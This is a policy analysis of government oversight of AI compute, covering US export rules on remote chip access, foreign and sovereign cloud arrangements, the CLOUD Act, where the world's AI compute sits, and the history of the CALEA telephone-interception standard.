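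In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. The manufacturer therefore has to ask the data centre about its customers, and the data centre has to trace Tamarack's owners back to Shenzhen. The rule also explicitly requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence", which includes checking for indirect ownership or control.

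Delivery of the chips does not end the matter. If the Malaysian company bought them for local customers and took on Tamarack a year later, it would need a licence at that point. This applies even to a company that had no part in the original export. Nor does it help that the chips sit inside a foreign-made server, because the usual allowance in export law for small amounts of American content doesn't apply. A company with no office in the United States thus has what amounts to a KYC duty under American law. The threat behind it is the loss of future chips, which for a data-centre operator is probably worse than a fine. (The rule also threatens countries that tolerate evasion, with import restrictions among the possible penalties.)

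Data centres may struggle to perform this duty. In *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, Haslam (2026) describes two California-based companies with Chinese parents. One was a "preferred partner" of Nvidia, and the other had changed its name after the US government blacklisted its parent. In *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, Ganguly (2026) uses corporate records to trace a web of companies connecting Megaspeed, another large customer, to past investment by the Chinese state. US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips. Sources differ on its nationality, with Stan calling it a Singapore company and Johnson a Chinese one.

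Nvidia has customers like these even though it has far more at stake and more lawyers than a mid-sized data centre in Malaysia, so the data centre will not always screen its customers better. Paper checks should still stop customers that make little effort to hide their parent company. They also leave a record of what the customer declared, which investigators can use if the declaration turns out to be false.

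The rule's larger limitation as AI oversight is that its requirements depend only on which country a customer belongs to. A French or American developer could train a dangerous model on 100,000 chips in Malaysia, and the data centre would not have to tell anyone what the developer was doing. BIS receives an application when a covered customer is involved, but otherwise gets no information about how the chips are used. The government also allows some advanced chips into China. Since January 2026, a separate rule in the Federal Register, the one that makes recipients run KYC checks on remote users, has allowed licences for some exports to China and Macau, up to half the volume of the same product sold in the United States.

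### Proposals in Congress and from Microsoft

The November rule also leaves a gap within the United States. It applies to chips that leave the country or change hands abroad, and the Bureau of Industry and Security describes its target as "overseas data centers". If a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, the chips stay in the country, and the rule doesn't obviously apply.

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that Commerce could control remote access to a chip as it controls the chip's physical export, wherever the chip was. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, which suggests that the principle has support in both parties, but the bill still needed the Senate's agreement. It would leave providers' duties to later rules, so it would not by itself require any provider to identify or report a customer. It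 would, however, give rules on remote access a firmer legal basis than a reinterpretation of "export" that the next administration could reverse.

The Cloud Security Act, a bill of June 2026, relies on voluntary reporting. This may be easier to pass than a mandate, but the providers with something to lose from a report are the least likely to volunteer one, and their reports matter most. Microsoft has gone further and called for mandatory customer screening. In 2023 it had already proposed requiring companies that run powerful AI data centres to know who their customers are. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this, since it already employs compliance staff and smaller competitors would have to hire them. But its position also makes sense on the merits, because a provider that voluntarily turns away a suspicious customer loses the business to a rival that asks fewer questions. A duty on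 all providers removes that incentive to accept suspicious customers.

### Europe, China and the host states

The EU's AI Act puts no duties on compute providers as such. Its "provider" is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. That company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the compute threshold, or after the company learns that it will. It must also keep technical documentation that includes the compute used for training. If Tamarack offered its model in Europe, it would have these duties, and the data centre that rented it the chips would have none. If Tamarack understated its compute, the Commission would have no routine report under the Act from the data centre to check the figure against.

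Other European laws do impose duties on data centres and cloud companies. Under the NIS2 Directive of 2022, medium-sized and large providers must manage their cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents to a national authority. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month later. The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so about 400 H100s can reach that threshold. European authorities collect these yearly figures from facilities about half the size of those the American rule covers, but the figures do not include information about customers.

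The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which began to apply in August 2026, is closer to an oversight interface. A prosecutor in one member state can order a cloud company's representative in another to hand over stored data, normally within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation applies only to criminal proceedings, but it shows that European governments can agree on deadlines and standard forms for cross-border requests.

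The United Kingdom imposes fewer duties. Its Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018 require larger cloud providers to report serious incidents to the data-protection regulator within 72 hours. A government bill introduced in November 2025 would extend such duties to data centres, in most cases those with at least 1 megawatt of capacity. As in the EU, providers must report service failures and break-ins, but not who is using their services to train a model.

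China's law gives the state the broadest access. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 applies to "network operators", which include cloud companies. They must keep network logs for at least six months and give technical support to the police and the state security service. For services such as network access, they must also verify users' real identities. These duties have no compute threshold. Separate rules on generative AI, from 2023, require companies that offer AI services to the public to register their algorithms and, in many cases, pass a security assessment. An authority that can obtain almost anything on request has less need for regular reports, but it has to know what to ask for.

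In the countries that host data centres for foreign customers, the most specific rules concern the chips. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of advanced American AI chips, with at least 30 days' notice to the authorities. The permit requirement is meant to stop chips from leaving Malaysia and does not cover people using them from abroad, a practice that the November 2026 rule targets. In the Gulf, conditions have come through American licences. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved sales to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, each up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that the companies met security requirements and reported to the American government.

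The table lists the main measures. Few of them both apply to compute providers and use a compute threshold. Commerce did not finish the one proposal that would have required providers to report training runs to a government.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Trigger | Information | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US remote access rule | Chip exporters; owners and operators of data centres abroad | Over 12,000,000 TPP for companies based in China, Macau or other embargoed states | Licence application, after checks on customers' ownership | BIS | In force since 19 November 2026 |
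| US rule on five countries | Parties shipping advanced chips there | Shipment to a company with a US headquarters or parent | Regular reports, in place of a licence | BIS | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| US identity checks (2024) | US IaaS providers and, through them, foreign resellers | Any foreign customer | Identity, owners, payment; yearly certificate | Provider's files; BIS | Proposed, never finished |
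| US training reports (2024) | The same | Foreign customer training a large model | Identity, operations, dates, chips, security | BIS | Proposed; Order 14110 revoked |
| Remote Access Security Act | Nobody until Commerce writes rules | Remote access to controlled chips | Left to later rules | Commerce | Passed by the House, January 2026 |
| Cloud Security Act | Nobody; reporting is voluntary | Provider's own decision | Voluntary reports | US government | Bill of June 2026 |
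| EU AI Act | Model developers | 10²⁵ training operations | Notification; technical documentation | European Commission | In force |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Cloud and data-centre companies | Significant security incident | Warning, notification, final report | National authority | In force through national laws |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Data-centre operators | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Energy and water use | European database | In force |
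| UK NIS Regulations | Larger cloud providers | Serious incident | Incident report | Data-protection regulator | In force |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network operators | Official request; some duties are constant | Logs, identities, technical support | Police and state security | In force |
| Malaysian chip permit | Exporters and shippers | Advanced US chips leaving or crossing Malaysia | Permit application, 30 days' notice | Trade ministry | In force since July 2025 |

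## Do sovereign clouds weaken oversight through compute?

Whether duties like these apply to a sovereign cloud depends on who owns and runs it, but sellers use "sovereign" for almost any combination of owner and operator. *The Sovereignty Gap in Compute* (2026), an Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure paper aimed largely at investors and buyers, says some European executives believe they are buying shared sovereign infrastructure when they are buying access to infrastructure that American companies control. For oversight, the useful questions are who owns the chips, who operates them, and which governments can force the operator to disclose information.

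### Five arrangements sold as sovereign

The simplest arrangement is an ordinary American cloud service hosted in local data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run groups of data centres, called regions, in many countries, and promise to keep customers' data in the region they choose. The American company owns the chips and runs the control plane, the software that assigns machines to customers and enforces access rules. S&P Global considers the control plane the most sensitive component for sovereignty, because whoever controls it controls the infrastructure.

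In a second arrangement, a separate local unit runs the cloud. Amazon's AWS European Sovereign Cloud has its own German companies and EU-based staff, though Amazon still owns the unit. Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), an Amazon-sponsored presentation, lists limits on operators' access and the ability to keep running through disruptions among the cloud's principles.

In a joint venture, a local company runs software that it licenses from an American one. The French defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software, while Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's. S&P Global counts S3NS among the European providers that offer legal independence. That seems fair with respect to court orders, but S3NS still needs updates from Google, and the US government could tell Google to stop supplying them.

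Locally owned providers such as OVHcloud and Scaleway in France and IONOS in Germany don't have an American partner in that position, though S&P Global notes that they lack the scale and AI capabilities of the large American platforms. Finally, some states own the cloud themselves. The EU and its member states jointly own a network of supercomputers, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund is the main owner of Humain.

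| Arrangement | Owner of the chips | Operator | Governments that can compel disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local region of a US provider | US company | US company | Host state; United States |
| Separately staffed European unit | European subsidiary of a US company | The subsidiary's staff | Host state; probably the United States, through the parent |
| Joint venture on licensed US software | Local company | Local company, with US updates | Host state; the United States if the US partner can get at the data |
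| Locally owned provider | Local company | Local company | Home state; sometimes other states where it does business |
| State-owned cloud | State, or a fund or company it owns | Public body or state company | The state that owns it |

Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell as sovereign AI. It finds that these products can increase domestic control, but often change how a country depends on foreign suppliers rather than ending that dependence. Nearly all of the five companies use American-designed chips.

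### The CLOUD Act and conflicting orders

The "probably" in the second row comes from the US Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. It requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. The law followed a dispute that began in 2013, when US investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that an American warrant had no force in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress settled the matter by passing the act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule.

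The location of the server therefore makes no difference, and the nationality of the staff may not make much. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure reads "control" to include any administrative pathway to the data. An American parent that truly had no such pathway into its European unit might have a defence, but it would have to show this to an American court. A Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French approval. (He added that it had not happened.)

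Most discussion of the Act concerns private messages and files, but its coverage of customer records matters more for compute oversight. With a subpoena, US investigators can obtain a customer's name and address, the types of service it used and for how long, and how it paid. They need a court order for more detailed usage logs, and normally a warrant for the contents of files. So the easiest information to get is roughly what a KYC check and a bill contain. A prosecutor investigating Tamarack, the imaginary Irish company with a parent in Shenzhen, could obtain its records from an American provider's Dublin data centre without asking Ireland. Encrypting its files would not help Tamarack much, because its billing records would still be readable.

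But the CLOUD Act can't replace an oversight interface. Investigators need a case and a customer to ask about, so an authority that has never heard of Tamarack won't ask about it. The Act doesn't require providers to verify identities, measure computation or report anything unless asked.

The EU's data-protection regulation recognises a foreign court's order for personal data only if the order rests on an international agreement, such as a legal-assistance treaty. A provider in Germany could therefore receive an American order that European law forbids it to obey. The CLOUD Act gives providers a specific right to challenge such an order if the country whose law it conflicts with has signed an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia have. Otherwise, providers depend on the general discretion of American judges.

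Other governments issue orders of this kind. In 2024, Canadian police obtained one that required OVHcloud, through its Canadian subsidiary, to produce customer data from servers in France, Britain and Australia. An Ontario court upheld it in 2025, although French officials had warned the company that complying outside official channels would break French law. A European owner therefore offers less protection from foreign courts than providers advertise, at least if the company has subsidiaries abroad.

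### Where the compute is

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These estimates come from customs records, which are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. The American share is growing, and *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) puts it at 78% for the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are slower on average. Figures for Europe are scarce. A chart in MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), which draws partly on Epoch AI's data, puts the EU below 5% and China at 15%.

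The rest is spread thinly across many countries. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that an Oxford census counted 225 cloud regions and found AI chips in 132 of them, across 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had infrastructure for training.

Counting compute by location understates American control over it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. If they also operated 48% of the AI chips abroad, between 81% and 85% of the world's AI compute would be in the United States or under an American operator abroad, depending on whether one applies the 48% to China. This estimate is rough because investment is only a proxy for compute.

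The largest single sites are even more concentrated. The five largest in Epoch AI's database are all in the United States. The table compares them with sovereign projects from several countries. Its last column is based on chips running at 40% of peak speed, as assumed for Tamarack's chips, and a whole site working on one job.

| Site or project | Owner | H100 equivalents | Time to perform 10²⁵ operations |
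|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 5 hours |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 7 hours |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 8 hours |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 9 hours |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 9 hours |
| EU "gigafactory" (planned, minimum size) | Public and private partners | 100,000 | 3 days |
| Chips licensed to G42 or Humain (each) | G42 or Humain | about 88,000 | 3 days |
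| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 | 4 days |
| EU "AI factory" (maximum size) | Mainly public | 25,000 | 12 days |

The European figures come from the think tank interface, which describes plans for 19 AI factories and five gigafactories. The figure for G42 and Humain is based on the 35,000 Nvidia chips that Washington approved for each company, counting each chip as about 2.5 H100s.

Huawei's data center at Horinger shows that outsiders can estimate a cloud's computing capacity even when its owner reports nothing. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on and around the buildings. Chips turn electricity into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI estimated a total of 286 megawatts for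 four buildings. It then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips would fill them, and estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones were in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or about 5.5% using the database's higher figure for Colossus 2. Only two other Chinese sites seem likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000, and does not identify the customers. A provider's billing records would show both the site's capacity and its customers almost exactly.

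Epoch AI's data is incomplete even at this level of detail. Its site database covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026, according to *AI data centers*. Its ownership figures also put a significant minority of compute under "Other", a category Epoch AI can't fully break down. Small sovereign clouds would mostly fall into that category.

### More authorities and more places to go

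The simplest argument that fragmentation weakens oversight is that more authorities have to cooperate. If each of the 33 countries with AI chips in their cloud regions had an authority, there would be 528 pairs of authorities, each with its own legal obstacles to sharing files. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects fragmented national AI systems to bring interoperability problems and diverging regulation, and Whyman warns of isolated "splinter clouds".

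This concern is much weaker for the largest projects, because the United States and China together have about 82% of the compute. The other 31 countries would average less than 0.6% each. Poleg shows that the two countries also account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models. An American law on compute providers would cover most of the world's frontier training whether or not Denmark or Brazil built a national cloud. Cooperation with China would be difficult for reasons unrelated to sovereign clouds elsewhere.

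A related fear is that customers will move to wherever the rules are loosest. Chinese companies already cross borders for compute. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts their remote use of foreign clouds at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, so foreign clouds were adding about 50% to the compute inside China. The forecast came just before the US rule of November 2026, which targets this remote use.

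These customers moved mainly because they could not get the chips at home. Their example shows that renting abroad is practical on a large scale, but not that a reporting duty alone would drive customers away. Reporting is a small burden for an honest developer, while moving means new contracts, new engineers and possibly slower chips.

The largest developers would also have trouble finding enough capacity in sovereign clouds. All five European gigafactories at their minimum size would provide the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, and 19 AI factories at their maximum size would add 475,000. Their combined capacity would be little more than half of the 1.7 million H100 equivalents OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

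But the argument from size has a weakness. As the last column of the table shows, a site far smaller than Colossus 2 can still reach legal compute thresholds. One European AI factory could reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 12 days. It could reach 10²⁶, the reporting level in the revoked US order, in 116 days, and a gigafactory could do so in 29. A developer could choose among many sovereign clouds for a moderately large project that Washington or Brussels would want to know about.

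### When the state owns the cloud

A government that has spent billions on a national data centre wants its capacity used. If a favoured customer trains a dangerous model there, officials would have to investigate their own project and perhaps cancel its biggest contract. The risk that they will avoid doing so is greater if the cloud does badly, because the operator of a half-empty data centre can't easily turn customers away. Whyman says that sovereign infrastructure has a poor record and often becomes a stranded investment.

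States own a fairly small part of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, private companies' share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, as the total power of private clusters grew 2.7-fold a year and public clusters 1.8-fold. In May 2025, the largest known public machine, El Capitan at a US government laboratory, had less than a quarter of the performance of the largest private one. Some Gulf companies are large enough to be exceptions, but the American licences for G42 and Humain require them to report to the US government. Those two companies will have an outside supervisor for as long as they want more American chips.

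The same conflict of interest is larger in the private sector. Colossus 2 and Prometheus belong to companies that develop AI models, and together they have the equivalent of 2.2 million H100s, more than twice the combined size of the European projects. With a state-owned cloud, a government at least holds the records and could use them without a new law or court order.

The best counterargument is that sovereign clouds could strengthen oversight. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that powerful companies can disregard a country's rules when it has no computing capacity to fall back on. A government whose hospitals and universities all depend on one American provider will hesitate to ban that provider for hiding a customer. Even a modest alternative makes the threat of a ban believable. A local operator is also easier to inspect. Its managers live in the country, a domestic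 court can summon them, and they can't plead a conflict with American law if they have no American business.

Few governments have so far used the powers this argument describes. The EU has gone further than most in regulating AI and in planning its own clouds, but its AI Act places no reporting duty on compute providers. Most governments promote national clouds for growth, resilience and independence from the US government. These aims give them good reason to control a cloud, but no particular reason to ask what its customers are training.

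### Secrecy as a selling point

Some buyers want sovereign compute because certain authorities can't inspect it. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure describes European and Gulf buyers exploring operators incorporated outside the "Five Eyes" countries (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), with no American handling their data. It doesn't name the buyers, and its paper encourages providers to serve this market, so the size of the demand is hard to know.

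A sovereign cloud can protect records from foreign courts without keeping them secret from its own government. S3NS promises its customers distance from American law, but it is still fully subject to French law. If France required compute providers to report, S3NS would have to comply. US authorities, however, could no longer get the records directly and would have to ask the French government. Whether that weakens oversight depends on whether France collects the information and is allowed to share it.

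Some technical forms of sovereignty weaken oversight more, because they also prevent the provider from seeing how its chips are used. In an air-gapped installation, a company delivers a complete cloud to the customer's own building, with no internet connection. The company knows how many chips it delivered but may receive no ongoing record of what they do. In effect, the customer becomes its own provider, and compute oversight loses the independent observer it relies on. High cost limits this somewhat. By the Alliance's estimate, a facility with dedicated buildings, hardware and staff costs about five times as much as a typical shared sovereign cloud, so it suits governments and armies better than start-ups.

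Rules about metadata could have a similar effect on a wider scale. Metadata here means the usage records and technical readings a provider collects while running the machines. S&P Global warns that such records can be as sensitive as the data itself, and sovereignty rules increasingly restrict who may see them. In *Cloudbusting*, Brackett (2025) objects that policymakers often focus on limiting what cloud providers can see, when they should worry more about attackers. Such limits are also a concern for compute oversight, because a provider that could not collect readings such as power draw would have little beyond billing records to show how its machines were being used.

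Horinger shows that contracts cannot hide a building. At sites that large, secrecy conceals who the users are and what they do, but not the rough amount of compute. Satellite images reveal far less about a few racks of chips in an ordinary data centre.

### A total that no provider sees

Suppose Tamarack rents 2,100 H100s, 700 from a provider in each of three countries. Suppose also that each country requires a provider to report any customer that reaches 12 million TPP, the American licensing threshold. Each provider supplies about 11.1 million TPP, so none has to report Tamarack, even though its total is 33.2 million, nearly three times the threshold.

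Counting operations over time gives the same result. In a year at 40% of peak speed, each provider's chips would perform about 8.8 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold. Together they would perform 2.6 × 10²⁵, which exceeds it. Even if all three providers kept perfect records and obeyed the law, no authority would learn that Tamarack had passed either limit.

How much the missing total matters depends on whether Tamarack is training models or running them. Three unrelated providers in three countries lack the fast connections needed to train one large model together. Splitting a single run across them would make it much slower, so three separate, smaller models are more likely. Inference is easier to divide because each request can run on its own at any site. A company that used thousands of copies of a model could easily spread them over a dozen clouds. The missing total is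 therefore a moderate problem for thresholds on training and a serious one for any attempt to oversee large-scale use.

This problem already exists without sovereign clouds. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from several companies, and the contracts can form chains. Brackett describes a deal in which Google uses CoreWeave's data centres to supply compute to OpenAI. CoreWeave's direct customer is then Google, and OpenAI may appear only in Google's records. An authority that added up both companies' reports might count the same chips twice, and one that saw only CoreWeave's might miss OpenAI. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, so such chains are not rare. These companies are all American, so one government could demand every contract. But with three sovereign clouds, each authority may lack the legal right to see what the other two have.

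Trade records give an idea of what combined data can reveal. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap of more than $3 billion consistent with chip smuggling. Neither country's figure looks suspicious by itself. The researchers could compare the two because customs offices classify goods by a common code and publish the totals. No such code exists for compute use, and providers don't publish their customers' totals. (Who might create a common format, by treaty or technical standard, is a separate question.)

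### How long will the dependence last?

If most sovereign clouds depend on American companies, the United States can supervise them from a distance. An export licence gives the most leverage before the chips leave the country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* points out that control through operators complements export controls, because a government can use it on chips that are already abroad.

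The stronger dependence is on the chips themselves. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026 (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). Without access to foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. A country that wants a large sovereign cloud before then has almost no choice but to buy chips from an American designer, on whatever terms the US government attaches.

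This is good evidence that sovereign clouds can't yet escape American rules, but the November rule depends on a customer's nationality, not on what the customer trains. The US government could make reporting of large training runs a condition of its chip licences. It would then have information about other countries' companies that their own governments might lack, which sovereign clouds are supposed to prevent.

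When the United States uses its leverage, it also gives buyers a reason to seek alternatives to American suppliers. They can replace an American operator with a local one in a few years, as France has begun to do with S3NS and Bleu, but replacing Nvidia would take much longer. The United States may therefore lose its influence through operators well before it loses its influence through chips.

### Leading models and everything else

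Fragmentation has so far done little to weaken oversight of the most powerful models. The few companies that train them are well known, their largest sites are in the United States, and no sovereign cloud is large enough to train these models. Oversight there is limited because American law sets no compute threshold above which providers or developers must report training runs to the government.

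Smaller users are harder to oversee, and they account for a lot of compute. Most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading laboratories, according to a May 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. Some of the rest goes to harmless work such as ranking search results, but some goes to companies that adapt or run models released by others. A customer needs only 758 H100s to pass the American threshold, so a single European AI factory with 25,000 could hold 32 such customers. Smaller customers can choose among dozens of countries, can divide their use, and are less likely to attract attention. Sovereign clouds make this easier, and American leverage over chip sales is too blunt to use against a customer that rents a few hundred chips.

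The line between the two groups also moves. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in August 2024. At that rate, a gigafactory with 100,000 H100 equivalents is about 27 months behind Colossus 2 and roughly as powerful as the world's largest site in mid-2024. Regulators can mostly ignore such a site if they care only about the most advanced model at any moment. But the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, such as the ability to help with a biological weapon, keeps falling while the sovereign clouds keep growing, so regulators who worry about a fixed level can't ignore it.

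## How did telephone operators come to share standard interception interfaces?

An authority that needs information from dozens of sovereign clouds is in much the same position as police in the 1990s, when they began to deal with many telephone companies instead of one. Until then, police could tap a telephone with little help. A pair of copper wires ran from each subscriber to the local exchange, and a technician only had to attach a second pair. If a problem came up, the police and the local monopoly settled it privately, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994). The committee considered it a drawback that neither the public nor legislators knew about these arrangements.

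Several changes made the old method unreliable. Digital exchanges turned speech into streams of bits and carried many conversations on one cable, so listening to the cable was no longer enough. Call forwarding could send a call for a suspect's home number to another telephone, so that it never reached the tapped wires. Mobile phones had no wires to tap. (People called the problem "digital telephony", but the committee pointed out that call forwarding had already caused trouble on older, analogue networks.)

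The number of telephone companies was also growing. The American Bell System broke up in 1984, and European countries opened their telephone markets to competition during the 1990s. A suspect could use one company for local calls, another for long-distance calls and a third for a mobile phone, and each company might have bought its exchanges from a different manufacturer.

American telephone companies had been required to help with authorised wiretaps since 1970, when Congress changed the law after a court sided with a company that had refused. But no court had decided whether a company also had to design its network to allow wiretaps. In the early 1990s the FBI asked Congress for legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* recounts the FBI's argument that digital technology was making interception increasingly difficult.

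### What CALEA requires

In 1994, the U.S. Congress passed the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA), which requires telephone companies ("carriers" in the Act) to build networks in which an authorised interception will work. The Act gives the police no new power to intercept communications, since other statutes determine when they may do so.

A carrier must be able to isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them without picking up anyone else's. It must be able to do the same for "call-identifying information", such as the numbers at each end of a call, if that information is reasonably available to it. It must deliver both in a format the government can send over its own lines to a location off the carrier's premises. It must do all this without disturbing the subscriber's service, compromising other people's privacy or revealing the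 interception.

The delivery requirement changed police work the most, because officers no longer had to sit in the exchange. The Act also requires that if a mobile subscriber under surveillance passes into another company's network, the first carrier tell the government which company has taken over.

The committee wanted to balance interception against privacy and the development of new technology, and several limits in the Act reflect this. No agency may require a carrier or manufacturer to adopt a particular design, or forbid it to introduce a new feature. A carrier doesn't have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them. The Act exempts private networks and "information services", which include email.

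Agencies could not dictate designs, so the Act leaves industry to turn these general requirements into technical specifications. Under its safe harbour, a carrier that follows a publicly available standard from an industry association or standards body counts as compliant. If no standard exists, the carrier must still meet the general requirements and bears the risk of getting them wrong. Carriers therefore had a good reason to agree on a standard. Anyone who considers a standard deficient can ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecom regulator, to set a different one, and the FBI could overturn a standard only by persuading the FCC. Because most carriers buy their exchanges, they also depend on the Act's requirement that manufacturers supply the necessary features at a reasonable charge.

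Another rule is that an interception inside a carrier's exchange can start only with both a lawful authorisation and a deliberate action by an employee of the carrier. Someone outside the government therefore handles every order, and the police can't switch on a tap themselves, unlike Russia's security service, which can do so under its system of direct access.

The government also had to pay for part of the work. Congress authorised $500 million, mainly for changes to equipment that carriers had installed by 1 January 1995. If the government didn't pay for a change, the old equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced it or upgraded it significantly. Carriers normally had to pay for changes to newer equipment. The Attorney General also had to estimate how many interceptions might run at once in each area, and carriers didn't have to add capacity until the government agreed to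 pay for it. These rules forced the government to work out what its demands would cost, but they also let carriers with old exchanges delay changes until the government paid.

### The dispute over the first standard

Carriers had until 25 October 1998 to comply. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), an audit of the programme, describes how they missed that date. In June 1996 the FBI published a document setting out the capabilities that law enforcement wanted. In December 1997 an industry group published the first standard, J-STD-025, which included many of these capabilities but left out several. By March 1998 the FBI and the industry still disagreed about what the Act required, carriers had not modified any equipment, and the FBI had not paid them anything.

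That month the Justice Department asked the FCC to add nine missing capabilities, which became known as the "punchlist". One concerned the digits a caller keys in after a call connects. Somebody using a calling card first dials the card company and then enters the number they want to reach, so police would learn very little from a record of the first number alone. But people also key in bank account numbers and PINs this way. Police can get an order for call data more easily than an order for content, and the engineers could not design the feature until somebody decided whether these digits were call data or content.

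The FCC first postponed the deadline to June 2000 because no available equipment met even the industry's own version of the standard. In August 1999 it required six of the nine capabilities. The industry appealed, and in August 2000 a federal court sent four of the six back to the FCC for reconsideration. In April 2002 the FCC again required all six and gave carriers until 30 June 2002. The Congressional Research Service (2008) gives that date as the final deadline for upgrading all systems, almost four years later than Congress had planned.

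Carriers and the FBI blamed each other. Carriers told the auditors that the FBI opposed any standard that lacked even one of its requirements, when it could have started with the basic ones and added more later. They also said that manufacturers needed 18 to 24 months to develop the software, so every unsettled question delayed the whole project. The FBI replied that the Act let the telephone industry decide what the police needed. The FBI had one vote in the standards groups. In 2003 it stopped actively working on a standard for wireless data after the group had rejected its contributions several times.

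Both complaints seem fair, and both follow from the safe harbour. Congress let industry draft the standards first, which kept the FBI from designing the telephone network but made litigation likely whenever industry and the FBI disagreed about the scope of the duty.

### What $450 million bought

The FBI spent about $450 million on interception software, including about $400 million for licences to the basic software. It bought these nationwide licences from manufacturers such as Nortel, Lucent and Motorola because it expected a better price than if it reimbursed each carrier separately. Carriers could then install the software free of charge.

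But the licences didn't cover the cost of activating the software. In 2006 the FBI estimated that it was active on only 10% to 20% of the exchanges, or "switches", in fixed-line networks. The figure was about 50% for mobile switches from before 1995 and 90% for newer ones. At one fixed-line carrier, none of the 1,900 old switches were compliant, while all 300 newer ones were.

Activation, the missing step, was fairly cheap, at least for some carriers. In 2005 the FBI agreed to pay two of them a total of $4.5 million to activate 1,825 old switches, or about $2,500 per switch. Another carrier had first asked for $170 million, which the FBI considered unjustified. None of these carriers had much reason to hurry, since the law treated their old switches as compliant in the meantime. Over the next two years the FBI spent only $4.6 million more, according to the Justice Department Office of the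 Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008).

The estimate of 10% to 20% may be wrong. The five fixed-line carriers that the auditors interviewed reported that 2,909 of their 5,420 switches, or 54%, were compliant, but nobody could check whether these carriers were typical. Twelve years after the Act, carriers had no duty to report whether they complied, and the FCC did not have a complete list of carriers, because the states license them.

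It had not taken anyone to court over them either, although a judge could impose a penalty of up to $10,000 a day. The FBI explained that it had nobody to sue, because old switches counted as compliant and the FCC kept granting extensions for newer ones. About 1,400 carriers applied for extensions in the first round alone. An industry representative concluded instead that the government had never found a case in which it lost important evidence because of a carrier's failure. But some local police forces said that they didn't seek an order when they knew a carrier couldn't carry out the interception, so these failures never appeared in the records.

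The delays probably did less harm than these figures suggest. By then, almost 90% of interceptions were on mobile networks, where most switches were ready, and the auditors found only a limited effect on criminal investigations. Where the software was active, it made wiretaps much faster to start.

### The extension to broadband and internet telephony

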